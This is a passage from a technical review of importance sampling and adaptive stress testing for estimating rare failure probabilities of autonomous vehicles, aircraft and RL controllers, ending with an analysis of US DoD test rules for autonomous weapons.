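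O'Kelly and colleagues used fewer runs for the camera-based driver, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. They trained with 20,000 runs, then drew 50,000 for the estimate and compared it with 50,000 direct runs. The weighted estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the direct ones at all four thresholds. They consider the weighted estimates better calibrated, and three of the four have smaller standard errors. But they had no million-run reference for this driver. Smaller standard errors don't show that the estimates are correct, because a proposal that missed some of the failures would also produce lower estimates with smaller standard errors.

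Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha continued the work in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) with a more flexible kind of adaptive importance sampling. They wanted a test that developers could rerun after every software change.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

The cross-entropy method and AST both need a score for how close a run came to failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) uses only a record of whether each run failed. It tests two kinds of software trained by reinforcement learning. One drives a car around a track in a racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a simulated human body and fails if it falls over.

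The body controller shows how misleading ordinary testing can be. It fell about once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need more runs than the controller's entire training, which used fewer than 300,000.

Because failures were scarce, Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in the system's training, when it failed much more often. They trained a neural network on those records to predict f(x), the probability of failure from a starting condition x (a track shape or a standing pose), and used its predictions to choose which conditions to run.

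The best proposal here differs from the ideal one in the second section because the same starting pose may lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. The second moment of the weighted score is ∫ f(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx, and the q that minimises it is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Suppose two poses are equally common, and one always ends in a fall while the other does so once in 100 runs. The tester should run the dangerous pose ten times as often as the safer one. At 100 times as often, the rare falls from the safer pose would carry very large weights.

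To sample from q, the tester draws a starting condition from p and keeps it with probability √f(x). This costs almost nothing, since it needs only the neural network and not the simulator. The results below compare the method with direct simulation. The search figures are medians over five versions of each system, and an estimate counts as good if it falls within a factor of 3 of the true value 95% of the time:

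| | Racing car | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, direct | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in the search | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs for a good estimate, direct | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs for a good estimate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving in the estimate | 14 times | 34 times |

The savings are far smaller for the estimate than for the search. A search can return to the single worst known condition, but an estimate has to cover all the conditions that lead to failure, including those predicted to be fairly safe. Counting the time spent training the predictor, finding a failure was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the body.

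Uesato and colleagues made one of the more thorough checks against direct simulation, with 5 million runs for the car and 20 million for the body. Their method's estimates converged to the same values, so at least in these two cases the predictor had not missed an important group of failures. They acknowledge that it could miss one if the finished system failed in ways that its weaker versions never did. An algorithm generated the tracks and another trained controller produced the poses, so neither p came from the real world.

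They also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the body controller from different stages of training. Direct testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the weighted estimates fell less than a third as often as the one direct testing would have picked. Reliability went up and down during training, so the latest version was not the safest.

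### Real cars in simulated traffic

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a physical automated vehicle in traffic modelled on naturalistic driving data. They trained a search agent to decide when one of the other cars should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most moments of a drive involve no danger and provide little information for training, so Feng and colleagues deleted them from the training data and joined up the critical ones.

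The other cars follow the naturalistic distribution except at critical moments, which also helps keep the weights stable. The ratio p/q equals 1 for most steps, so only a few factors can make the product over a long drive erratic. Feng and colleagues report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in naturalistic traffic.

The automated vehicle drove on a highway track and an urban track while a computer fed it simulated cars as if they were there. The braking, steering and onboard software were real, which removes one source of doubt. The tests didn't check p, however, because the other drivers still came from a model, and how often they would really cut in front of an automated vehicle remained an assumption.

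### A commercial truck

By 2026, researchers had used these methods to find failures in commercial driving software, but not to estimate how often those failures happen. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, write that almost all earlier demonstrations used simple academic driving software. In the cut-in scenario, Torc's planner had no collisions in 2,000 direct runs, but AST caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%, or nine runs.

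Both percentages are rates under biased sampling, not failure probabilities, and they depend on the search settings. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST on the same planner, its collision rate was 96% with the default settings, 45% with a smaller penalty for runs without a collision, and 3% with a faster learning rate, although the truck was equally safe in all three cases.

The two methods also found different failures. AST's collisions needed far less plausible noise, with an average log-density under p of −2,870, against −1,491 for the diffusion model's. The gap corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰, though the comparison is rough because runs end at the collision and so differ in length. AST's collisions also resembled one another, whereas the diffusion model's were more varied, and their noise was about as likely as the noise in ordinary direct runs. Of the diffusion model's nine collisions,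 four were unavoidable by the time the danger became apparent, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

Although "importance sampling" is in their paper's title, Warner and colleagues report no weights and no reweighted probability. They could in principle calculate weights for AST, because its learned policy draws each choice at random from a density with a known formula. But the policy concentrates on one narrow and very unlikely group of failures, so a weighted estimate from it would almost certainly be far too low. The diffusion model's density is hard to compute. The only evidence about the truck's failure probability in this scenario is the upper bound of 0.15% from the 2,000 direct runs, and that bound holds only under the assumed noise.

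Warner and colleagues did not compare the simulated noise with that of a real sensor. They argue this is unnecessary because a sensor that meets the specification makes errors no larger than those in p, so the truck should be at least as safe in reality as in the simulation. This argument accounts for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. The collisions depended on noise that kept pushing the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. Because p draws an independent error at every time step, it gives twenty errors in a row that are each at least one standard deviation to the left a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. A sensor mounted slightly askew could produce that sequence on every trip and still meet a limit on the size of its errors.

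Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns shared by many sequences, to reduce 300 AST collisions to three typical noise patterns. These patterns caused collisions again in every scenario the researchers tried. The AST policy, without retraining, also caused a collision in all 200 runs when they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away. Torc could search its road recordings for stretches where the sensors made errors similar to the three patterns. How often these errors occur would be the first measured evidence of how likely such a collision is.

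## When is an unbiased estimate badly wrong?

An unbiased estimate has the right average over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the experiment once. If almost every repetition gives a number that is too low and a very rare one gives a number that is far too high, the average can still be exactly right. Importance sampling can behave like this even without an opponent, either because the proposal misses a failure mode or because the weights multiply over a long scenario. An estimate can also be accurate for the base distribution p but wrong about real use because p itself is wrong.

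### A proposal that misses a failure mode

Suppose again that a system fails when a standard normal disturbance Z is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000, half of it from each side. The tester knows only about the failures above 4 and draws scenarios from a normal distribution centred at 4.

In a batch of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 fail. The estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 0.07 in 100,000. The true value is almost 50 standard errors away, even though the estimate looks precise.

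The estimator is still unbiased, because the curve centred at 4 gives every value of Z a positive density. A draw below −4 occurs about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs, and its weight is at least exp(24), or 26 billion. A batch of 10,000 runs that contains such a draw estimates the probability as about 5 million. This happens in one batch in 160 billion, just often enough to raise the average over all batches from 3.2 in 100,000 to the correct 6.3 in 100,000. The formula for relative error gives about 10¹⁷ runs for a 10% error, compared with 1.6 million for direct simulation.

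Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Their system fails when Z is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but any batch of practical size gives an estimate close to the probability of the upper side alone, with a small apparent error. The missed side can also be the more likely one. If the system fails above 4 or below −3, the failure probability is 138 in 100,000, but the tester still reports 3.2 in 100,000.

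### Why the usual checks can't see it

In practically every batch, all 10,000 draws lie above −4. The runs are then identical to those of a system that fails only above 4, for which 3.2 in 100,000 is the right answer, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two systems.

The standard error is calculated from the spread of the scores in the batch, which contains no scores from the lower side. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that approximating an estimator's variance is usually harder than approximating the quantity itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that checking the sample variance is a weak test in general. For any tolerance, the sample variance will probably fall below it within a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is.

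Another common check is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single run has all the weight. For rare failures, the result depends on which runs the tester includes. Over all 10,000 runs in the example, the effective sample size is only a few, because the proposal isn't designed to approximate p. It is just as low for the system that fails only above 4, where the estimate is excellent, so a tester using all the runs would reject a good estimate. Over the failing runs alone, it is about 1,800 for both systems, so a tester using only those runs would accept a bad estimate.

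*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) measures how misleading a high effective sample size can be. The target distribution has eight peaks in 16 variables, and the sampler covers only one of them. Its effective sample size was 98% to 99.6% of the number of draws, although it missed 87% of the probability. Neural networks that had learned two of the eight peaks had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. Within a peak that the sampler fits well, the weights are nearly constant, so the effective sample size is high however many other peaks there are. A sampler that scatters its draws over empty regions has a low effective sample size, although it may be less dangerous than one that misses peaks.

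In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), Elvira, Martino and Robert also doubt that the formula reasonably approximates what it is supposed to measure, because its derivation relies on so many assumptions. A newer check fits a curve to the largest weights to judge whether rare, enormous ones are likely. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes this check as local. If the target has two isolated peaks and the sampler covers only one, the weights are constant and the check detects no problem.

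Finding a missed mode takes information from outside the batch. *Yes, but Did It Work?* suggests starting several searches from widely scattered points. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes a measure that shows when several proposals are redundant, for methods that run many at once. A tester could use it to detect that the proposals have crowded into one failure mode, but not to locate another.

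Testers can't avoid the problem by replacing weights with splitting. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on a two-variable problem with two failure modes and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one mode. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though their reported relative error was usually below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with two normal distributions was accurate.

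Some missed failure modes barely affect the estimate. If the system fails above 4 or below −6, the lower side contributes only 0.003% of the failure probability, so an estimate that ignores it is practically correct. Yet the formula for relative error gives a requirement of about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs, because the rare draws below −6 would have enormous weights. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for this reason that a proposal often doesn't need to cover every failure mode. But a tester can apply this argument only after finding out how probable the neglected modes are.

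### Weights that multiply over long scenarios

Suppose a scenario has 100 independent standard normal disturbances, and the tester shifts the mean of each one by 0.5. The shift is mild, and the second moment of the weight for one disturbance is only exp(0.25), or about 1.28. For the whole scenario, it is exp(0.25) raised to the 100th power, which is exp(25), or about 70 billion.

The natural logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with mean −12.5 and standard deviation 5. The average weight over all scenarios is therefore exactly 1, but a typical scenario has a weight of about 4 in a million. Half of the total weight belongs to scenarios that turn up less than once in 3.5 million runs, so a batch of 10,000 runs usually gives an average weight of around 0.1.

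The effective sample size reveals this problem, because a few runs carry almost all the weight. The standard error is less reliable. When scores can't be negative, the relative error that a tester calculates from a batch can't exceed 100%, which it reaches when a single run supplies the whole total. The true relative error here is about 270,000%.

The damage depends on what counts as failure. If the system fails when the 100 disturbances add up to more than 50, the shift is ideal. It moves the total by five standard deviations, just as the curve centred at 4 moved a single disturbance by four. Every failing run has a weight below 4 in a million, and about 570 runs give a relative error of 10%. But if failure depends only on the first ten disturbances, shifting the other 90 makes failures no more common and multiplies the second moment by exp(22.5), about 6 billion. A long scenario is therefore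 manageable if the proposal changes only the disturbances that affect failure, as Delecki and colleagues' network could do for the F-16.

The second moment can exaggerate how many runs a tester needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the required number is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the proposal to the distribution the tester wants to reproduce. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies this rule to rare events, where that distribution is p restricted to the failures. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) states that the variance can overstate the number of runs by any factor. When the 100 shifted disturbances are used to reproduce all of p, D is 12.5, so the rule gives about 270,000 runs, while a calculation from the variance gives 7 trillion for a relative error of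 10%.

The rule is only a rough guide. In this example, 270,000 runs would typically capture about 30% of the total weight. The rule is reliable only if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, and when a failure mode is missed they form two separate groups. For the system that fails above 4 or below −4, the rule gives 47 million runs, but failures below −4 turn up only once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. A tester also can't calculate D without knowing how the failures are distributed.

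### Capping the weights

A defensive mixture limits the damage from both problems. For each run, the simulator draws the scenario from the tilted proposal with probability 90% and from p with probability 10%. The mixture's density is then at least a tenth of p everywhere, so no weight exceeds 10.

For the system that fails above 4 or below −4, a failure on the lower side now turns up about once in 316,000 runs and has a weight of about 10. A batch of 10,000 runs still misses that side 97% of the time, and its estimate is then half the true probability. But reaching a 10% relative error now takes about 8 million runs instead of 10¹⁷. Direct simulation needs a fifth as many, and a mixture that draws 10% of its runs from p never needs more than about ten times as many as direct simulation. If the tilted proposal was already good, the mixture needs a little over 10% more runs than the tilted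 proposal alone.

In a long scenario, the simulator has to choose between the two distributions once per run, not at every step. Lipkis and Agogino made the choice at every step of their landing test, so their cap of 20 applied only to the weight of each step. If they had chosen once at the start of each run, the weight of the whole run could not have exceeded 20.

When the tester knows all the failure modes, a mixture with one component for each works better. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) shows that when a proposal is aimed at one mode, its relative variance on distant modes grows exponentially with sequence length. With k components mixed equally, the weights on each mode are at most k times those of a proposal built for that mode alone. Where the exact answer was known, the estimates were within 2% of it. The defensive mixture is less precise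 but protects against modes that nobody has found.

### Upper bounds with a guarantee

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), the method that Arief and colleagues propose, estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. It assumes that if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in all of its disturbances. Arief and colleagues call this property orthogonal monotonicity. With this assumption, a single safe run rules out failure in a whole region. If a system passes with a gust of strength 3 and a sensor error of 2, it must also pass with any weaker gust and smaller error. The method has two stages:

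1. The tester runs a batch of scenarios, which can come from any search, and marks the region that the safe runs rule out. A neural network then learns a smooth boundary that lies inside this region. Everything beyond the boundary counts as a failure, whether or not the system would really fail there.
2. An optimiser finds the most probable point in each part of this enlarged failure region. Importance sampling, with one normal curve centred on each of these points, then estimates the region's total probability. This stage uses the neural network instead of the simulator to decide which draws fail, so it costs little.

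The enlarged region contains every real failure, so unexplored areas make the bound loose but not too low. Suppose a system fails above 4 or below −4, and the tester has safe runs up to 3.9 on one side but only down to −2 on the other. The method counts everything below −2 as a failure and reports a bound of about 2.3%. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, and it shows the tester that the negative side needs more runs.

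Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate is unlikely to fall below the true probability by more than a margin that the tester chooses. The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. The guarantee holds even if the neural network is inaccurate, but the bound is then looser. The disturbances must follow a normal distribution or, in the 2021 version, another distribution without heavy tails.

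Orthogonal monotonicity is the more restrictive assumption. It is plausible when the danger is that the car in front brakes too hard, which resembles the driving problem that Arief and colleagues tested. It often fails for aircraft on crossing paths, because a gust can push one aircraft into a near collision while a stronger gust pushes it safely past. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no guarantee for such systems.

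A bound can also be too loose to be useful. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) introduces Deep Importance Sampling, which uses the neural network only to choose the proposal and scores each run by what the system really does. It compares this method with the upper bound (which it calls Robust Deep IS) and with a version that refines the bound in several rounds. One test was a simulated car with another vehicle cutting in ahead and a third following behind. The other was a neural network that classifies traffic signs from images with random noise added. The table gives each result as a multiple of the estimate from direct simulation:

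| Method | Car | Traffic signs | Guarantee against underestimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Importance Sampling | 1.01 | 1.02 | None |
| Upper bound | 5.3 | 14.3 | Yes, if the system is orthogonally monotone |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 2.5 | 9.5 | Yes, on the same condition |

The close agreement for Deep Importance Sampling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison value came from only 1 million direct runs. According to the study, a 10% relative error would take about 18 million direct runs. That implies around 5.5 misclassified signs per million runs, so the comparison value has a relative error of over 40%. In the traffic sign test, the researchers also stopped looking for dominating points (the most probable points of the failure region) after 72 hours, when they had found 100, although they believed there were far more. Their estimate could therefore have missed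 a sizeable part of the failures without the comparison showing it.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, offer a guarantee that assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region. They start with a set of initial conditions from which a simplified model predicts that a system will stay safe, and bound the probability that it fails in a more realistic simulator. The proposal is a defensive mixture, so no weight exceeds a known cap W. After N independent runs, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

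average score + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the scores. The last term allows for rare failures with large weights that the batch doesn't contain, so the bound holds even if the proposal misses a failure mode. The guarantee assumes that the runs are independent, that the tester can calculate every weight exactly, and that p is correct.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the upper bound from importance sampling was 1.38%, and a standard bound from direct simulation was 1.43%. The importance sampling bound held even though the region targeted by the proposal distribution didn't include all the failures. In a second test, with a car braking behind another, the true probability was 0.85%, and the importance sampling bound approached it faster than the direct one.

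Neither of these failures was rare. For rare failures, the last term of the bound is large compared with the probability being estimated. At 95% confidence, this term is about 8.6W/N. With 10% of p in the mixture, W is 10, so 10,000 runs can't give a bound below 0.86%. For the system that fails above 4 or below −4, that is about 136 times the true probability. By the rule of three, direct simulation gives a bound of 0.03% after 10,000 runs without a failure. To show that a failure probability is below one in a million, a tester would need about 86 million weighted runs, compared with 3 million direct runs without a failure. The weighted bound is better only when failures are common enough for direct simulation to count many of them.

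### When the base distribution is wrong

All these guarantees concern the failure probability under p. As *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial losses, puts it, the estimate is unbiased "under the nominal measure", meaning the distribution that the analyst assumed. If p is wrong, a precise estimate answers the wrong question, and rare failures are very sensitive to small errors in p. The table shows the probability that a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 4 when the tester has assumed a standard deviation of 1:

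| True standard deviation | Failures per 100,000 runs | Compared with the tester's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 times |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | the same |
| 1.1 | 13.8 | 4.4 times |
| 1.2 | 42.9 | 13.5 times |

An error in the assumed standard deviation matters more when the failure is rarer. If the threshold is 6 and the true standard deviation is 1.1 rather than the assumed 1, failure is 25 times as likely as the tester thinks.

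Measuring p well enough can therefore take more effort than the simulation. If an engineer estimates the standard deviation of a sensor error from 200 independent measurements, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10% either side. The failure probability could then lie anywhere between the values in the first and third rows of the table, a 31-fold range, while 450 weighted runs reduce the simulation error to about 10%. This calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve out to four standard deviations, and 200 measurements would almost certainly include no errors that large.

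The result of an AST search changes much less. The most likely failure in this example is a disturbance of exactly 4, whichever standard deviation in the table is used. Lipkis and Agogino similarly argue that small errors in the disturbance model have a very large effect on direct sampling but matter less when likelihood is only part of a search agent's reward.

A tester who has saved the runs can recalculate the estimate for a different p without running the simulator again. Whether a scenario fails doesn't depend on p, so only the weights change, from p(x)/q(x) to p′(x)/q(x), where p′ is the new base distribution. The four draws in the second section were 3.2, 4.1, 4.7 and 5.6, with q centred at 4. Raising the standard deviation of p to 1.1 multiplies the weights of the three failures by 3.9, 6.2 and 13.8, and the estimate rises from 0.000061 to 0.000253. Four draws are too few to estimate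 either probability well, but the ratio of the two estimates, 4.1, is close to the true ratio of 4.4 because both estimates use the same draws.

This method fails when a region that q hardly ever sampled becomes likely under p′. Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −4, the stored draws come from the curve centred at 4, and engineers then discover the sensor has a constant bias of −1. The true failure probability rises to 1,350 in a million. The reweighted estimate falls to 0.3 in a million, because the stored runs contain no failures below −4 and the bias makes failures above 4 rarer.

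Long scenarios can also make the estimate badly wrong. If the runs draw each disturbance from a standard normal distribution, reweighting them to a standard deviation of 1.1 gives an average squared weight of 1.02 per disturbance. These averages multiply across a scenario, reaching about 10 for 100 disturbances and more than 500 billion for the F-16 scenario's 1,200. Reweighting also can't correct a simulator that wrongly shows the system passing a scenario it would really fail, because it changes only how likely each scenario is.

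Reweighting also requires a specific p′. A tester who can't narrow p′ to a few candidates needs a bound that covers a range of distributions.

### A limit in place of a measurement

Warner and colleagues took p for the self-driving truck from the sensor specification, arguing that the errors of real sensors are skewed, expensive to characterise and specific to one set of hardware. In the direction of travel, the standard deviation of the position error is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, and sideways it is 0.2 metres plus about 0.6% of the sideways distance. Any collision they find then relates to a safety requirement rather than to one particular sensor, and engineers can check separately whether a sensor meets that requirement.

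If every sensor that meets the specification makes the truck at least as safe as this p implies, the failure probability under p is an upper limit on the real one, which may be far lower. An upper limit is enough to approve a system, but not to compare two trucks or predict how many will crash. The limit also depends on smaller errors always being safer, which is much the same assumption as orthogonal monotonicity.

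Suppose a truck's planner ignores apparent jumps of more than 1.2 metres in the distance to the vehicle ahead because it treats them as sensor faults. Suppose also that overestimating this distance by between 1 and 1.2 metres leads to a collision. When the other vehicle is 50 metres ahead, a sensor at its permitted limit has a standard deviation of 2 metres and produces such an error 3.4% of the time. A better sensor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, produces one 4.4% of the time. Planners often filter out implausible readings, so a more accurate sensor could make a truck less safe.

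Warner and colleagues did not test whether the truck's planner behaves like this, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the gap between simulation and reality. If Torc later measured its sensors' real noise, it could reweight the 2,000 direct runs to match the measured distribution. But none of those runs ended in a collision, so the estimate would be zero whatever the noise was.

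## Do weapons testers use these methods, and what do their rules ask for?

Warner and colleagues could take p from a sensor specification because a truck maker decides how much error it will accept from a sensor. A weapons tester has no such specification for the enemy. US rules still require tests against an enemy who adapts, and the accompanying guidance recommends 29 methods for testing autonomous systems, but importance sampling and AST are not among them.

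### What the directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department requires realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, these tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. It must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The Department still cited this January 2023 text in its September 2025 guidance.

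The Department's 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" such performance and did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the new wording a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). That wording is also easier to justify, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon never fails.

The policy paragraph calls for a low probability of failure but sets no limit on it, and "sufficient confidence" isn't a statistical confidence level. If a weapon passes all 30 live firings in conditions drawn at random from real use, a tester can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that its failure probability is below about 10%. An official might accept that for a missile that sometimes falls short, but probably not for one that sometimes attacks friendly aircraft. Before testers could use the paragraph as a pass-or-fail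 test, somebody would have to define the failure, set a limit on its probability and supply p. The phrase "realistic and practicable" lets testers leave out countermeasures beyond an enemy's means, but it doesn't specify how often the enemy will use the others.

### The 2024 manuals

Two manuals from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, took effect on 9 December 2024. One of them, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers systems that use artificial intelligence or act autonomously. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Some of the best evidence for rare-event methods comes from systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as the racing car and simulated body that Uesato and colleagues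 tested, so the manual doesn't cover them. The exclusion applies to the system under test, so it doesn't stop testers from using reinforcement learning to search for failures.

DOT&E wants testers to use the latest science and gives three examples:

- **Differential testing** runs two systems on the same inputs and looks for disagreements, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS.
- **Combinatorial testing** chooses runs that together include every combination of a few factors. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but a few hundred runs can include every pair of values.
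- **Fuzz testing** feeds the software random or malformed inputs to make it crash or misbehave.

These techniques find faults but don't measure how often the faults occur. Reweighting the results can't always fix this, because a tester who picks a fixed set of combinations hasn't drawn them from a proposal distribution. Under the manual, however, testers should quantify risks "where possible".

The manual also requires an independent test dataset, which developers never see and which includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The average error rate on such a dataset depends on its mix of conditions. Suppose a target classifier makes errors on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and half of the test images are foggy. Its error rate on the dataset is 10.5%. If only 5% of real images are foggy, each foggy image should get a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each clear one 0.95/0.5,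 or 1.9. The weighted error rate is 1.95%. This is importance sampling with two kinds of scenario. The manual already requires testers to document the context of their data, which would give them part of what they need for this calculation. They would also need to know how often fog will occur in use, which depends partly on the enemy, who can wait for fog.

### Can a simulator be trusted where failures happen?

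The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers accreditation, the official decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular purpose. It replaced several older memos. In one of them, DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation Used in Operational Test* (2016), the director expected test plans to name the metrics for comparing live and simulated data. In DOT&E's *M&S for T&E Guidance*, also older than the manual, the office wanted each accreditation tailored to its specific intended use and considered validating the whole system more important than validating every component.

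Importance sampling makes it harder to validate a simulator against live tests, because it takes most of its runs from conditions that live tests almost never reach. Take the system that fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, and suppose testers check the simulator against 30 live firings. The chance that at least one firing has a disturbance above 3 is about 4%. If the real weapon fails above 3.5 and the simulator wrongly puts the boundary at 4, the firings will almost certainly match the simulator's predictions. The true failure probability is then about seven times the estimate, and adding more weighted runs won't correct the error. A simulator accredited for predicting average performance isn't necessarily fit for estimating rare failures.

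The Department of Defense's most detailed advice on testing autonomous systems is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It describes simulation as a complement to live testing rather than a replacement, and recommends government-owned simulators so that a developer's goals don't influence the results. It also advises testers to run the weapon's actual software where practical, model uncertainty, and keep checking the simulator against physical tests. Testers may have to negotiate contracts to get that software, though a compiled copy would be enough for some black-box methods, as it was for Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X.

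The Department also warns that decision software may run properly only in real time. If a simulated engagement lasts one minute, the 3 million failure-free runs needed to show a failure probability below one in a million would take one machine almost six years. If importance sampling with a good proposal needed 1,000 runs, they would take about 17 hours. This limit on speed gives weapons testers a strong practical reason to consider importance sampling.

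### Coverage and probability

In the Department of Defense guidebook, "coverage" means the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions could together produce billions to trillions of combinations. At one run per second, running a trillion combinations would take about 32,000 years.

A tester can estimate a failure probability without running every combination of conditions, because the precision of direct simulation doesn't depend on the number of combinations. But the runs must be random draws from the distribution p. The guidebook lists enemy actions among the input factors, alongside temperature and visibility. Weather records can supply p for temperature and visibility, but nobody has a comparable source for enemy actions. Coverage testing avoids this problem because a tester can examine a condition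 without knowing how common it is.

Most of the guidebook's techniques for finding failures share this advantage:

| Technique | What the tester gets | Does the tester need p? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Weaknesses that a simulated enemy can exploit | No |
| Failure path testing | Sequences of events that lead to errors, and how the system handles them | No |
| Outlier search | Runs with unusual results | No |
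| Boundary testing | A map of where performance changes quickly | No |
| Automatic domain randomization | Many varied scenarios, within ranges that the tester sets | No |
| Performance growth curves | A failure rate and a forecast | Yes, because the rate depends on the mix of test conditions |

In adversarial testing, the Department uses AI both to search for a system's weak points and to imitate a realistic enemy. A search agent that is good at breaking the simulator may not behave like any real force, but it may find faults that a realistic enemy would miss. The guidebook acknowledges that assumptions about the enemy may not represent real threats. It suggests a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating tests for autonomous vehicles as further reading.

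### Searching for the boundary

The guidebook groups two techniques under automated outlier search and boundary testing. Outlier detection looks for results far from the average, for example by counting standard deviations, and it flags many harmless cases. If results follow a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations flags about 2,700 runs in a million even when nothing is wrong.

Boundary search looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result. It can be very efficient when there is only one disturbance. Suppose the system passes at 0 and fails at 8, with one boundary between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary locates it to within 0.008 after ten runs. If the boundary is at 4 and p is a standard normal distribution, the tester can then calculate the failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000 to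 within about 3%, without drawing any random scenarios. With many disturbances, the boundary is a surface that may have several separate pieces, and the search can miss one of them, just as a proposal can.

The Department of Defense guidebook doesn't take this second step from a boundary to a probability. It recommends using the boundary to decide which conditions to test live, which makes sense when nobody can supply p. It names three tools:

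- the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins and colleagues described in 2017 in an article about testing unmanned vehicles for the Navy's fleet;
- BEAST Mode, short for Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques, which works with the statistics program JMP;
- MARGInS, from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Lipkis and Agogino later developed their methods for getting probabilities from AST.

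The Department warns that the technique "requires sufficiently representative models and simulations". Importance sampling has the same requirement, but a simulator error may be easier to catch after a boundary search. A live test near the predicted boundary can show that the simulator put it in the wrong place, whereas a live test can't check a failure probability of one in a million.

### Randomised scenarios without weights

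Automatic domain randomization comes closest to importance sampling. Developers use it to train machine-learning models, and the Department recommends it for testing too. An algorithm varies the weather, terrain, sensor noise and other conditions within ranges the tester chooses. The guidebook warns that biased randomization can skew the results and that choosing realistic ranges takes expertise.

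Its account of the technique doesn't include weights, but testers could add them. Suppose they draw a disturbance evenly from −5 to 5, while in real use it follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails above 4. A tenth of the test runs fail, which is more than 3,000 times the true failure probability. The test density is 0.1 throughout the range, so each failing run's weight is ten times the density of its disturbance in real use. About 2,100 weighted runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 3.2 million direct runs. The test misses failures above 5, but they make up less than 1% of the total.

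The weights multiply, as in any long scenario, and with 20 disturbances drawn this way the average squared weight is about a billion. Testers would therefore have to widen only the ranges that matter and record how they drew every run. They would also need the real-world distribution p for each condition, which they might get for wind or sensor noise.

### Counting failures as the system improves

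The Department of Defense recommends measuring risk with methods from reliability engineering. Testers record events such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, plot them over time, and fit a curve to predict when the system will be good enough.

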